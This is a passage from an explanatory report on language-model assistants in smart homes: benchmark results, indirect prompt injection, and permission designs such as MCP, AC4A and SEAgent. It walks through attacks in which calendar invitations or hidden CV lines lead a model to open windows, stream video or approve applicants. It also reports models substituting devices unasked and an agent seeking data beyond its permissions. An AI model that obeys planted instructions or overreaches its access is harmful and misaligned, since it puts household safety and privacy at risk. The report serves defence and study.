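Apple told Stern that a December update would relax the rule by letting recognised users control locks and garage doors through Siri AI as well as on the screen, according to appgefahren's *Apple HomeView*. The first update, on 18 November, fixed other problems, such as Siri becoming unavailable after the owner set up a shared photo album, according to Appleosophy's *Apple releases HomeView Software 27.2.1 with Siri bug fixes and more* (2026). Once the December change arrives, Siri will be able to open doors without being any more intelligent, and the household's safety will depend on how accurately HomeView identifies who is speaking.

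Another of Stern's examples is harder to classify. Siri told her that HomeView had no camera, which was false. Apple called the answer an error and said it would fix it in December. But HomeView's chip processes faces in an isolated area and passes only limited data to the operating system, such as who is present and where. Siri may have had no access to the picture and no correct description of the device. In that case, the false answer was a failure of competence caused partly by a sensible restriction on access.

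### Scores in simulated homes

Product reviews can't show how often an assistant fails, because each reviewer tries a few requests in one home. Researchers have therefore built simulated homes where they can give many models the same tasks and check what happened to every device.

Seo and colleagues created 600 tasks, half of them impossible, and tested 18 models. Their simulated devices follow the Matter standard, and room conditions change gradually, as in a real house. The table shows the share of possible tasks that GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.1 (November 2025) completed. GPT-5.1 was the best model overall.

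| Type of request | Example | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | How humid is the kitchen? | 98% | 100% |
| Indirect request | It feels too sticky in here | 44% | 80% |
| Explicit command | Set the air purifier's fan to 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Action at a set time | Turn off the lights in ten minutes | 50% | 60% |
| Action when a device finishes | Turn off the lights when the dishwasher is done | 46% | 72% |
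| Two devices timed together | Make the dishwasher and washer finish together | 34% | 56% |

Each figure is based on only 50 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-4.1's score on indirect requests is also misleadingly low, because it often told lights to fade over two or three seconds and the simulator checked them before they had finished. When the researchers allowed for the delay, the score rose from 44% to 62%.

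Scheduling was the hardest part, and the researchers attribute some of the difficulty to the tools. When a model sends a command to an air conditioner, it gets an error message if something is wrong. But when it schedules a command for later, it gets only a confirmation that the software accepted the schedule, and no message if the command then fails. In an experiment where the system did report such failures to GPT-4.1, the model repaired 55% to 67% of them. With no report and only an instruction to check its work, it repaired at most 18.5%.

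The impossible tasks tested whether a model would tell the user that it couldn't help. When asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, GPT-4.1 turned on the living room heat pump instead. GPT-5.1 correctly explained the problem for 92% of impossible explicit commands but only 50% of indirect ones. Substituting a different device does something the user did not ask for, and it could be dangerous with an oven or a lock.

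Models with better scores also took longer. GPT-4.1 needed between 8 and 30 seconds for a typical task, while GPT-5.1 took more than 100 seconds on several types of task. Few people would wait that long for a lamp to turn on. Real products are quicker on simple commands, but TechRadar's reviewer waited 10 to 15 seconds for Siri AI to find a song a friend had recommended.

*SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, used newer models and larger homes, including one with 31 rooms and 135 devices. It has 1,100 tasks, and a model fails a control task if it changes anything the user did not ask it to change. Researchers tested 13 models in two setups. In the first, the model received a summary of the whole home and answered in a single step. In the second, it had to use tools to look up devices and their states, as a real assistant would.

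Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, completing 85.2% of the tasks with tools. It completed 94% of simple commands and 92% of vague ones, such as "the dining room feels like a steamer", but only 64% of requests to set up an automation. Tools helped most with vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 61% to 91% on these when it could look things up. But on automations, GPT-5.4 fell from 65% to 49% with tools, because working in several steps gave it more chances to make mistakes. All the models tested across house sizes were less reliable in larger homes.

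A third test, HomeBench, mixes valid instructions with ones that no device in the home can carry out. In October 2026, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* used HomeBench's multi-device tasks and found that most models scored lower when put in an agent loop. Small models did especially badly, which matters for products that run a small model inside the home to protect privacy.

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores don't show the limit of what models can do in December 2026. The pattern is more informative than the numbers. Models were close to reliable on direct commands, but not on plans that continued after the conversation ended. The simulated homes also leave out background noise, misheard words and broken connections, so a real product could do worse than its model did in the tests.

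### A general model in a narrow product

The older assistants were narrow because their software could interpret only fixed commands. The models behind Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri AI can discuss a legal letter or explain a proof, and these products are now limited in large part by the tools and permissions their makers supply. For example, HomeView has 15 built-in apps and no app store, according to TechRadar's *Apple HomeView isn't the iPad for your kitchen you might be expecting*. In January 2026 Google let home automations arm a security system but not disarm it. Cost is also a limit. In November Apple began testing a daily allowance for Siri AI, with paid upgrades for people who want more.

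Limits of this kind are easy to change. A company can add a tool and its description, and the model can then combine that tool with all the others. The company can remove a tool just as quickly.

A tool list is also less informative than a list of intents. A list of 20 tools is easy to read, but four calls in a row can follow

20⁴ = 160,000

different sequences, even before counting the rooms, times and temperatures that go into each call. Most of these sequences would be useless, and no one could check them all beforehand.

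Restricting the tools still works against direct requests. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, researchers asked their agent for information from parts of the system that it had no permission to reach. The agent tried to get the information with the tools it had, but never obtained any. The attempts were not malicious, since finding another way is what makes an agent useful when a device is offline.

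The same habit could matter more in a house with automation rules. In the earlier example of the heater and the window, an accident or a burglar's planning started the chain. A language model that can read the household's rules could find that chain by itself when someone asks it to let in some air.

The rules are also becoming harder to analyse. Since May 2026, Google has let users start automations with a plain description of something a camera might see, such as "raccoon near trash bin" or "person takes out the trash". Surbatovich and colleagues' test for linked rules relies on each trigger monitoring a known condition. A trigger that responds to anything a camera can recognise has no such fixed condition, so a household can no longer use its rules alone to work out everything its assistant might start.

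## Messages that act as orders, 2023 to 2026

An attacker needed a loudspeaker, a laser or a few minutes in the house to command an older assistant by sound or light. Commanding an assistant that uses a language model may require only the owner's e-mail address. Gemini and Siri AI answer questions about a user's messages and calendar by passing the text to a model. Other people wrote much of that text, and the model may follow instructions in it as though the user had given them.

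Security engineers call this prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. An attacker can do it directly, by typing or speaking to the model, or indirectly, by putting text in something the model reads, such as an e-mail, a web page or an invitation. Indirect prompt injection is the main danger for a household because the victim is the person using the assistant. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls it agent hijacking.

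### Instructions and material in one stream

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. David C is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the public and companies on computer security.

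The trick works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of text, and repeatedly predicts the next piece from everything before it. A developer can put labels around the CV and tell the model to treat it only as material, but the labels and the warning are themselves text in the same sequence. They make the model less likely to act on the hidden line, but they can't rule it out.

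Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Many websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never runs the input. David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because a language model has no separate channel for the material it reads, and that developers may therefore never be able to eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

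### A confused deputy with valid permissions

Suppose a household has given its assistant permission to read the calendar and to open a motorised window. A stranger has neither permission, and the window maker's server would reject a command from them. But most people can receive calendar invitations from strangers, so the stranger sends one containing an instruction to open the window. When someone in the house asks what is on this week, the model processes the invitation along with the other events and writes a call to open the window. The call carries the household's valid token, so the server accepts it and the window opens.

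The assistant has become a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records. The account settings were all correct, but nothing in the call shows whose words led to it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools can do.

Removing the model's access to either the calendar or the window would have prevented this. The stranger's text reached the model through the calendar, and the model needed control of the window to act on it. Permission to read is usually a privacy question, but it also affects who can give a language model orders.

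### Three Gemini applications and 14 scenarios

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested how far such attacks could go against the Gemini web and mobile applications and a version of Google Assistant that ran on Gemini. They used only their own accounts. The attacker in their study has ordinary computing skills, knows the victim's e-mail address, and sends an invitation, an e-mail or a shared document. The attack takes effect only when the victim asks Gemini a routine question, such as what meetings are coming up.

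Google had built some protection into the design. A central model, the orchestrator, planned each task and passed parts of it to specialised agents for the calendar, e-mail, home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working material stayed private. But the calendar agent had to return meeting titles when the user asked for them, so any instructions in a title reached the orchestrator, which could start all the other agents.

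The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each:

| Threat class | What the attacker's text affects | Scenarios and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini's replies in one conversation | Phishing (very high), abusive replies (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information that Gemini stores for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
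| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Another app on an Android phone | Streaming video of the user (critical), stealing e-mails (critical), a worm that spreads by e-mail (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), locating the user (high), downloading a file (medium) |

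In one recorded test, the assistant read out abuse and a false medical diagnosis. In others, the researchers asked about their meetings, and later in the same conversation the apartment's boiler came on or a window opened. The evidence is weaker for the disinformation and worm scenarios. The researchers relied on another researcher's earlier blog post for disinformation, and they described the worm as something attackers could build from the e-mail theft.

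In the video scenario, Gemini opened the meeting app Zoom, which already had the user's permission to use the camera, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting. Gemini did not need camera access itself. Its reach therefore included the permissions of other apps on the phone.

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. Their text lists ten such threats out of 14, which is 71%. Their table of results has separate entries for starting video streaming by invitation and by e-mail, and counting both gives 11 out of 15, or 73%. Both percentages are shares of a list of scenarios that the researchers chose, so they don't measure how many users are at risk.

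### Scoring an open window

The researchers adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing attacks on cars. The scoring combines ratings for impact and likelihood.

They rated the financial, operational, safety and privacy harm of each threat on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four ratings as the threat's impact. For an open window, they rated the financial harm negligible and the operational harm minor, since the owner can close it. They rated the safety harm severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy harm critical because someone could photograph the resident at home. The overall impact was therefore critical.

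For likelihood, they gave each threat between 0 and 3 points on six factors, with more points for an easier attack, and took the average. The last column of this table contains their estimates for an assistant with a set of defences that they proposed:

| Factor | Why the attack was easy | Points | Points with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | It takes the skills of a computing graduate | 2 | 1 |
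| Opportunity | The attacker can act at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | The attacker needs only an e-mail address | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | It takes less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User's part | The user asks a common question | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

The risk comes from looking up the two results in a matrix:

| Average likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
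|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to 1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to 1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

An average of 2.5 counts as very likely, which combined with a critical impact makes the window's risk critical. If the researchers had ignored privacy and considered only burglary, they would have rated the impact severe and the risk very high.

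"Very likely" is a misleading name for this score, because all six factors measure how easy an attack is, not how many people want to carry one out or how few homes have a motorised window connected to Gemini. A burglar may also find it simpler to break the glass. The rating is more useful as a warning about a house that has such a window, especially if the owner knows the attacker. Nassi and colleagues give the examples of a spouse or an employer trying to locate someone. Someone the owner knows is also more likely to get past a calendar setting that blocks invitations from unknown senders.

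Most attacks reported outside laboratories have had commercial aims or resembled ordinary e-mail fraud. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reported that Microsoft had found 31 companies using buttons on web pages to plant instructions in the memory of visitors' AI assistants. The companies wanted the assistants to recommend them later. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing e-mails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

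### How much risk would remain

The last column reflects five defences used together. The assistant would keep each agent's material separate, prevent one request from starting a chain of agents, and check text for signs of an attempt to start one. It would also ask the user before acting on anything that involved outside material. Finally, it would compare what it would do with and without the outside text and, if the two differed, ask the user.

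The last defence would have caught the window attack, because a question about meetings should not lead to a window command and a difference between the two runs would have been suspicious. But outside text should often change what an assistant does. When Siri AI copies dates from a school e-mail into the family calendar, the e-mail is the whole reason for the action. Someone who uses an assistant mainly for such tasks would have to answer a lot of questions.

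The researchers estimated that an attacker facing all five defences would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. That lowers the window's average to 1.17 and its risk to medium. Of the 14 scenarios, six fall to medium risk, four to low and four to very low.

This estimate is a judgement, since the researchers did not build the defences and test them against attacks. The window attack is also close to the next category up. One more point on any factor, for instance because an attacker needed weeks instead of months, would raise its average to 1.33, which would make the attack moderately likely and the risk high.

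### What Google changed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In a statement for the paper, Google said it had deployed the defences to all users before the researchers published. It described the attacks as "theoretical", although a video showed them opening a real window. It also thanked the researchers and treated the work as a high priority.

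Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Google defends Gemini against malicious instructions in e-mails and files. Separate machine-learning models, called content classifiers, scan for these instructions. If they find any, Gemini leaves out the unsafe material or gives no answer. Google also surrounds the content of the e-mails and files with reminders to the main model to do only what the user asked.

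Opening a link can leak private data, because the address can contain that data and the server that receives the request can record it. Gemini therefore doesn't load images from outside addresses, and it replaces suspicious links in its answers with a note that it has removed them.

Google also made Gemini ask users to confirm more kinds of risky action, including controlling devices and passing information between applications. If a user asks it to delete all of Saturday's events, for example, Gemini lists the events and waits for approval. When one of the defences stops an attack, Gemini notifies the user and links to an explanation.

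These layers have not stopped researchers from finding new flaws. In January 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had again used a calendar invitation against Gemini. The sender could have obtained a summary of the victim's private meetings. Google has fixed the flaw.

### What a confirmation can and cannot do

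Unlike a classifier, a confirmation doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, counts confirmation among Google's deterministic defences, which follow fixed rules and don't rely on a model's judgement. In the window example, Gemini would ask whether to open the window, and a user who had only asked about meetings would probably say no.

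Even if the rule ensures that the assistant asks, the user may not understand the question. The Echo in Portland asked its questions aloud and mistook parts of an unrelated conversation for the answers. Someone who is cooking or driving may also say "yes" without listening, particularly if the assistant asks many times a day and the answer is nearly always yes. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, researchers reported in June 2026 that they had also defeated a later version of Gemini's confirmation check. Google had mitigated that weakness in November 2025.

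Nassi and colleagues suggested that assistants show a countdown with a cancel button before risky actions, but they did not lower their risk scores for it because it relies on the user to stop the attack. The same objection applies to some of the defences they did count, because those also end with a question to the user.

Confirmations work best for actions that are rare and easy to describe, such as opening a window or paying a bill. They are less useful against information theft, because the harmful step may look like part of an ordinary answer. Unlike opening a window, the theft also can't be undone once a stranger has read the user's e-mail.

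### Can training and filtering remove the weakness?

Google argues for training and filtering on the grounds that developers can find attacks faster than attackers can use them. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. According to Gavish, staff catalogue each new attack, along with attacks from human testers, outside researchers and public reports, and software then generates many variants. Google uses some of these variants to retrain its classifiers and Gemini, and keeps others back to test whether the training worked on attacks that the models have not processed before.

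Google can update the defences on its own servers, so every user gets the changes at once, and an attacker whose method stops working must find another. Gavish reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine tasks, but gives no figure for the reduction.

Others argue that none of this creates a boundary between instructions and material. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter that blocks known phrases will always miss some. Training a model to prioritize the user's instructions has the same limit, because the model must still work out from the text which instructions are the user's. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), a report by the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, also concluded that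 training helps but is not enough protection on its own.

Neither side expects a complete fix. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that developers might never fully solve it. The two sides disagree about whether partial defences are good enough. When Google proposed combining several imperfect defences in early 2025, the programmer Simon Willison replied that defences based on rules of thumb would not be enough to release such systems responsibly.

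David C argues that developers should accept that some attacks will succeed, limit what those attacks can do, and avoid using a language model where the remaining risk is too high. Google has accepted part of this argument. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) recommends carefully limiting agents' powers and combining model-based defences with fixed security controls.

### Measured success rates

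The best evidence on how well models resist attacks comes from tests in which people or programs try to inject instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests that models share weaknesses and that a method developed against one may work on another.

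A low rate per attempt gives less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. The table combines results from four other tests:

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Gray Swan, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| | Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% |
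| | | 15 | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average rate | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Average rate | 2.87% |

The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the July 2026 figures from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the August result from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the share of attacks that the model resisted, so the remaining 2.87% succeeded.

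If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38

or 38%. The measured rate was 20%, so the attempts were not independent. Some tasks probably resisted nearly every attack, while others were easier. Repetition still made success more than six times as likely.

The numbers do not form a single trend because the tests differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 let through 0.5% of attempts in the competition but 4.7% of single attempts in the 2025 benchmark, which used attacks that Gray Swan rated "very strong". Cohen and Segal (2026) found in *ENT-IPI Bench* that eight leading models each failed in most of 147 workplace scenarios. Their employer sells AI security services and benefits from alarming results, but a model can also do well on one set of attacks and badly on another.

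Progress is clearer within a single test. On the July 2026 benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports a test of 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. The attack success rate was 3.7%, and it fell to zero when Anthropic added software that scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous actions.

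No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate as high as about 2.3% would still produce that result one time in 20. Real attackers look for whatever the defences miss rather than choosing at random. The result is good evidence for combining a well-trained model with checks on its actions, but weak evidence of how safe the model would be without them.

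The assistant that Nassi and colleagues attacked is harder to judge. A VentureBeat comparison of documents that developers had published by about June 2026 listed no injection success rates for Google's Gemini 3 models, one of which already powered Gemini for Home.

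## Permission rules for language-model assistants, 2024 to 2026

Attackers fooled every model in the public injection competition at least some of the time, so the harm they could do depended largely on which tools a model could call. In 2026 a household could let Google decide which tools to allow, choose device by device in a program called Home Assistant, or choose app by app on an iPhone. Researchers were designing finer rules, which could let an assistant read June's appointments but not July's.

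### The Model Context Protocol

A company that wants an AI application to use an outside service can write a connector for that pair. With 5 applications and 200 services, connecting every pair would take 5 × 200 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 205. Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all support it in some form, according to Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*.

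Google's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server as a proxy between an AI application and an outside system. To connect a home, the owner enters the server's address in the application and signs in through OAuth, which gives the application a token. The application gets a list of tools from the server and passes their names and descriptions to the language model. When the model writes a tool call, the application sends it to the server, which translates it into a command for the lamp or thermostat and returns the result.

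Every call goes through the server, so it is a good place to enforce access rules. But MCP leaves those rules to whoever runs the server. Engadget reports that many experts have criticised the standard for not enforcing authentication, and that data breaches have followed. Even a proper token check shows only that the agent may use the account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns businesses that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

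### Google's Home MCP

On 16 September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets outside agents read and control a Google Home. Constantin (2026), in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*, reports that a connected agent can reach every device, from Nest doorbells to Matter light bulbs, along with its event history. Google's early testers built agents that could tell a parent what the children did when they got home, with camera clips, or count the week's loads of laundry.

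No agent can unlock a door through Home MCP, even if the owner wants it to. This is stricter than the rule for Google's own assistant, which could unlock a door after the user gave a PIN. Google had already set a similar limit on its Gemini phone app. According to a Google help page, the app's Home extension could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors.

A fixed ban still works when the user is careless or an attacker has tricked the model, but it only blocks the actions it lists. Shivam points out in *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* that Google sets the restrictions itself and does not let users configure them device by device. A parent who connects an agent to keep track of the laundry therefore also gives it the record of when the children come home. The protection also depends on how complete Google's list of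 forbidden actions is. If the list covers unlocking doors but not opening motorised windows, for example, a burglar could still get in through a ground-floor window.

Google has finer rules for ordinary linked apps. According to Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*, a home's manager can grant or revoke an app's access by device type, and an app must pass certification before it can request access to locks. Google reasons that a holiday-rental app has a good reason to open doors and a film-streaming app does not. That reasoning is hard to apply to a general agent, which could have a reason to use almost anything in the house.

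Google warns in its documentation that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reports that Taylor Lehman, a Google product manager, advised users to read the developer policies and terms of service before connecting one.

The difficult setup probably keeps many careless users out for now. Home MCP is available only to US subscribers who pay $20 a month, and they must create a project on Google's cloud service, configure a consent screen and obtain credentials. However, Constantin notes that Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, in which case the agent would be setting up its own access.

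TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* reports that since an update dated 11 November, agents in Google Home can reach more devices and can create and manage household routines. These routines can run long after the conversation with the agent has ended. For instance, an agent could write a routine that opens a window whenever the room gets hot. To be complete, a ban on an action must therefore also cover the routines that an agent writes.

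### Home Assistant's exposed devices

Home Assistant is an open-source program that people run on a computer at home to control devices from many makers. It also has an MCP server, which Shivam contrasts with Google's because the owner chooses what to expose "entity by entity". An entity is a single sensor or control, such as one lamp.

Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools. The first, Device control, reaches only the entities that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The second can read all entities, logs and history and perform any action, but it works only for administrators. By default, the main address that an owner gives to an AI application offers both sets, plus any that add-on software adds later. An administrator who follows the setup instructions and keeps the defaults therefore gives an agent the ability to unlock a connected front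 door, which Google would refuse.

A careful owner can do much better than on Google's system by turning off the larger set and exposing the lamps and the thermostat but not the lock. A read-only option, off by default, removes every tool except those that developers have marked as changing nothing. The option applies to the whole address, so it can't make the lock readable while leaving the lamps controllable. Each set of tools also has its own address where the option has no effect, so an owner who copies one of these by mistake loses the restriction.

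Anthropic's Claude connects from the cloud, so the owner must make the home's control program reachable from the internet. Claude asks for permission before it uses a tool, unless the owner has chosen to always allow that tool.

### Siri's excluded apps

Apple's Siri AI can search a user's messages, photos and browsing history and can draw on other companies' apps, according to BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access*. Since Apple released iOS 27.2 in October 2026, iPhone users have been able to block Siri AI's access to any of these apps by adding the app to a list called Excluded Apps.

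Excluding an app blocks useful functions along with private data. Siri may no longer be able to draft an e-mail in Mail, send a text in WhatsApp, or answer questions about what is on the screen while the excluded app is open. Users can't use this list to let Siri send messages but keep it from searching old ones.

A list of exclusions also leaves access open to any app the user hasn't thought about, including apps installed later. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default, denying access unless it is explicitly granted.

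| | Google Home MCP | Home Assistant | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Google | The home's administrator | The iPhone's user |
| Smallest thing the user can withhold | The whole connection | One sensor or control | One app |
| Access if nobody changes a setting | Every device and its history, but no unlocking | Everything, if an administrator connects the agent | Every app that works with Siri |
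| What a careless user can expose | Camera clips and the family's movements | The same, plus control of door locks | Messages, photos and browsing history |

### Why access tends to grow

Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* argues that assistants become more useful with every app and data source they can reach. In the campaign group's example, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a nearby tapas restaurant and invite the book club. The assistant needs the user's location, calendar, contacts and messages, and the task fails if the user withholds any of them. Permission questions interrupt the automation that companies are selling, so the companies have a reason to ask fewer. Privacy International points out that an operating system can require these questions, but that a company is more tempted to drop them when it makes both the system and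 the assistant.

Users also have reasons to give an assistant more access. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and usually instruct through chat apps, and what it can do depends on what they connect to it. Google names it as one of the agents that work with Home MCP. Someone who has already connected their calendar could connect their home too, so that the heating comes on before they return from a trip. But a stranger could then send them a calendar invitation containing instructions that lead the agent to change the heating.

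If text from any connected resource can affect any other, *n* resources have

n(n − 1)

possible routes between them. Going from 5 resources to 10 raises the number from 20 to 90. Most of the useful combinations are among those routes, and so are the dangerous ones.

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* tested its agent with Home Assistant but decided against the interface for exposed devices, because that interface was very limited and excluded administrative tasks. It instead gave the agent wider access through a temporary token that the owner could revoke at any moment, and connected no critical devices. Leaving out critical devices was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but a family that wants an agent to repair its automations may have a lock and a boiler connected.

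Companies sometimes take privacy choices away from users. Privacy International cites Amazon's decision to remove the option for Echo owners to stop their devices from sending data to its servers, which Amazon said its new AI features required. Public criticism can also lead companies to add protections. In 2024 Microsoft presented Recall, a tool that saved a picture of a computer's screen every few seconds so that users could search for things they had seen. After an outcry, Microsoft turned Recall off by default, encrypted the pictures and required users to confirm their identity before viewing them.

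Privacy International wants assistants to get minimal access, only for as long as they need it, with records users can inspect and no screen for accepting everything at once. None of the three consumer designs comes close to meeting these conditions.

### AC4A: permissions for part of a calendar

In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) object that agents usually get access to all of a service or none of it. To add one event to a calendar, an agent typically needs access that also lets it read and change every other event. Their software, AC4A, intercepts each call an agent makes and checks it against permissions for particular resources.

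A permission in AC4A consists of a resource and an action. The resources form a tree, so that a year contains months and a month contains days, and permission for one branch covers everything below it. For example,

(Year 2026 :: Month June, read)

allows the agent to read any appointment in June 2026. It does not allow the agent to read July or to create an event in June.

When the agent makes a call, a function written by the calendar's developer works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions that the user has granted:

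Remaining = Need − Have

AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those a call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the agent asks for all appointments from 15 June to 15 July, and the developer's function rounds this to whole months. The call then needs permission for June and July. If the user has granted only June, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for July is missing. It does the subtraction separately for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to delete.

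AC4A applies the same permissions when an agent uses a website instead of a direct interface. It covers the forbidden parts of a page with dark boxes before the agent receives the page. An agent allowed to read a list but not change it would get the list with the "Delete" buttons covered.

Users can choose what happens after a refusal. The agent can ask for the missing permission or suggest a way to do without it. A language model can also work out the missing permission and either propose it to the user or grant it without asking. Sharma and Grossman call the last setting "YOLO" and acknowledge that it provides no security beyond a log. They also warn that prompt injection could manipulate the model that writes the permissions.

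AC4A was tested on two tasks. In the first, an agent playing noughts and crosses needed permission to view or delete the records of earlier games. In the second, an agent had to book a flight using Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the June calendar, the agent could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book a particular flight and separate permission to read the credit card.

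Every refusal worked as intended, but the researchers had deliberately made requests that should fail. They did not measure how often attacks succeed against AC4A or how many ordinary tasks an agent completes under it. The effort required is easier to estimate, since this one booking took at least four separate permissions.

Sharma and Grossman consider maintenance the main practical problem. Someone has to map each call or part of a web page to the resource it involves, and update the map when the service changes. They made a working map of Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the site could break it. Any part of a page that is missing from the map stays visible to the agent.

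AC4A also has no simple way yet to limit amounts. To allow purchases only below $200, a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. Knight Capital's order router needed a limit on amounts in 2012.

### Mandatory access control: labels for tools

AC4A doesn't check whose words led to a call. If the assistant has permission to open a window, AC4A allows the call whether it was prompted by the owner or by a stranger's invitation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAgent, a system Ji, Wu and colleagues designed to close this gap. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that one central policy applies to every program and the programs can't change it.

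SEAgent's policy refers to labels. Each tool has five, and for two tools in a home they might look like this:

| Label | Possible values | Reading e-mail | Opening a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | External | Physical |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Read | Execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | High | High |
| Integrity of the result | Trusted, unfiltered | Unfiltered | Trusted |
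| Privacy of the result | General, personal | Personal | General |

While the assistant works on a request, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information between users, agents and tools. Before a tool runs, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. The most important rule is roughly this:

unfiltered external tool → anything → tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity: **deny**

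If the calendar tool is labelled "external" and "unfiltered", this rule stops the invitation from opening a window. Any path from the calendar to the window triggers the rule, so SEAgent doesn't have to recognise the invitation as malicious.

Other rules cover untrusted databases and agents. In one of the researchers' examples, someone installs a web-search agent from an outside source. Hidden instructions make it ask the household's smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before every search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does, and it follows the request. SEAgent blocks the command because the path to the lock starts at an unverified agent.

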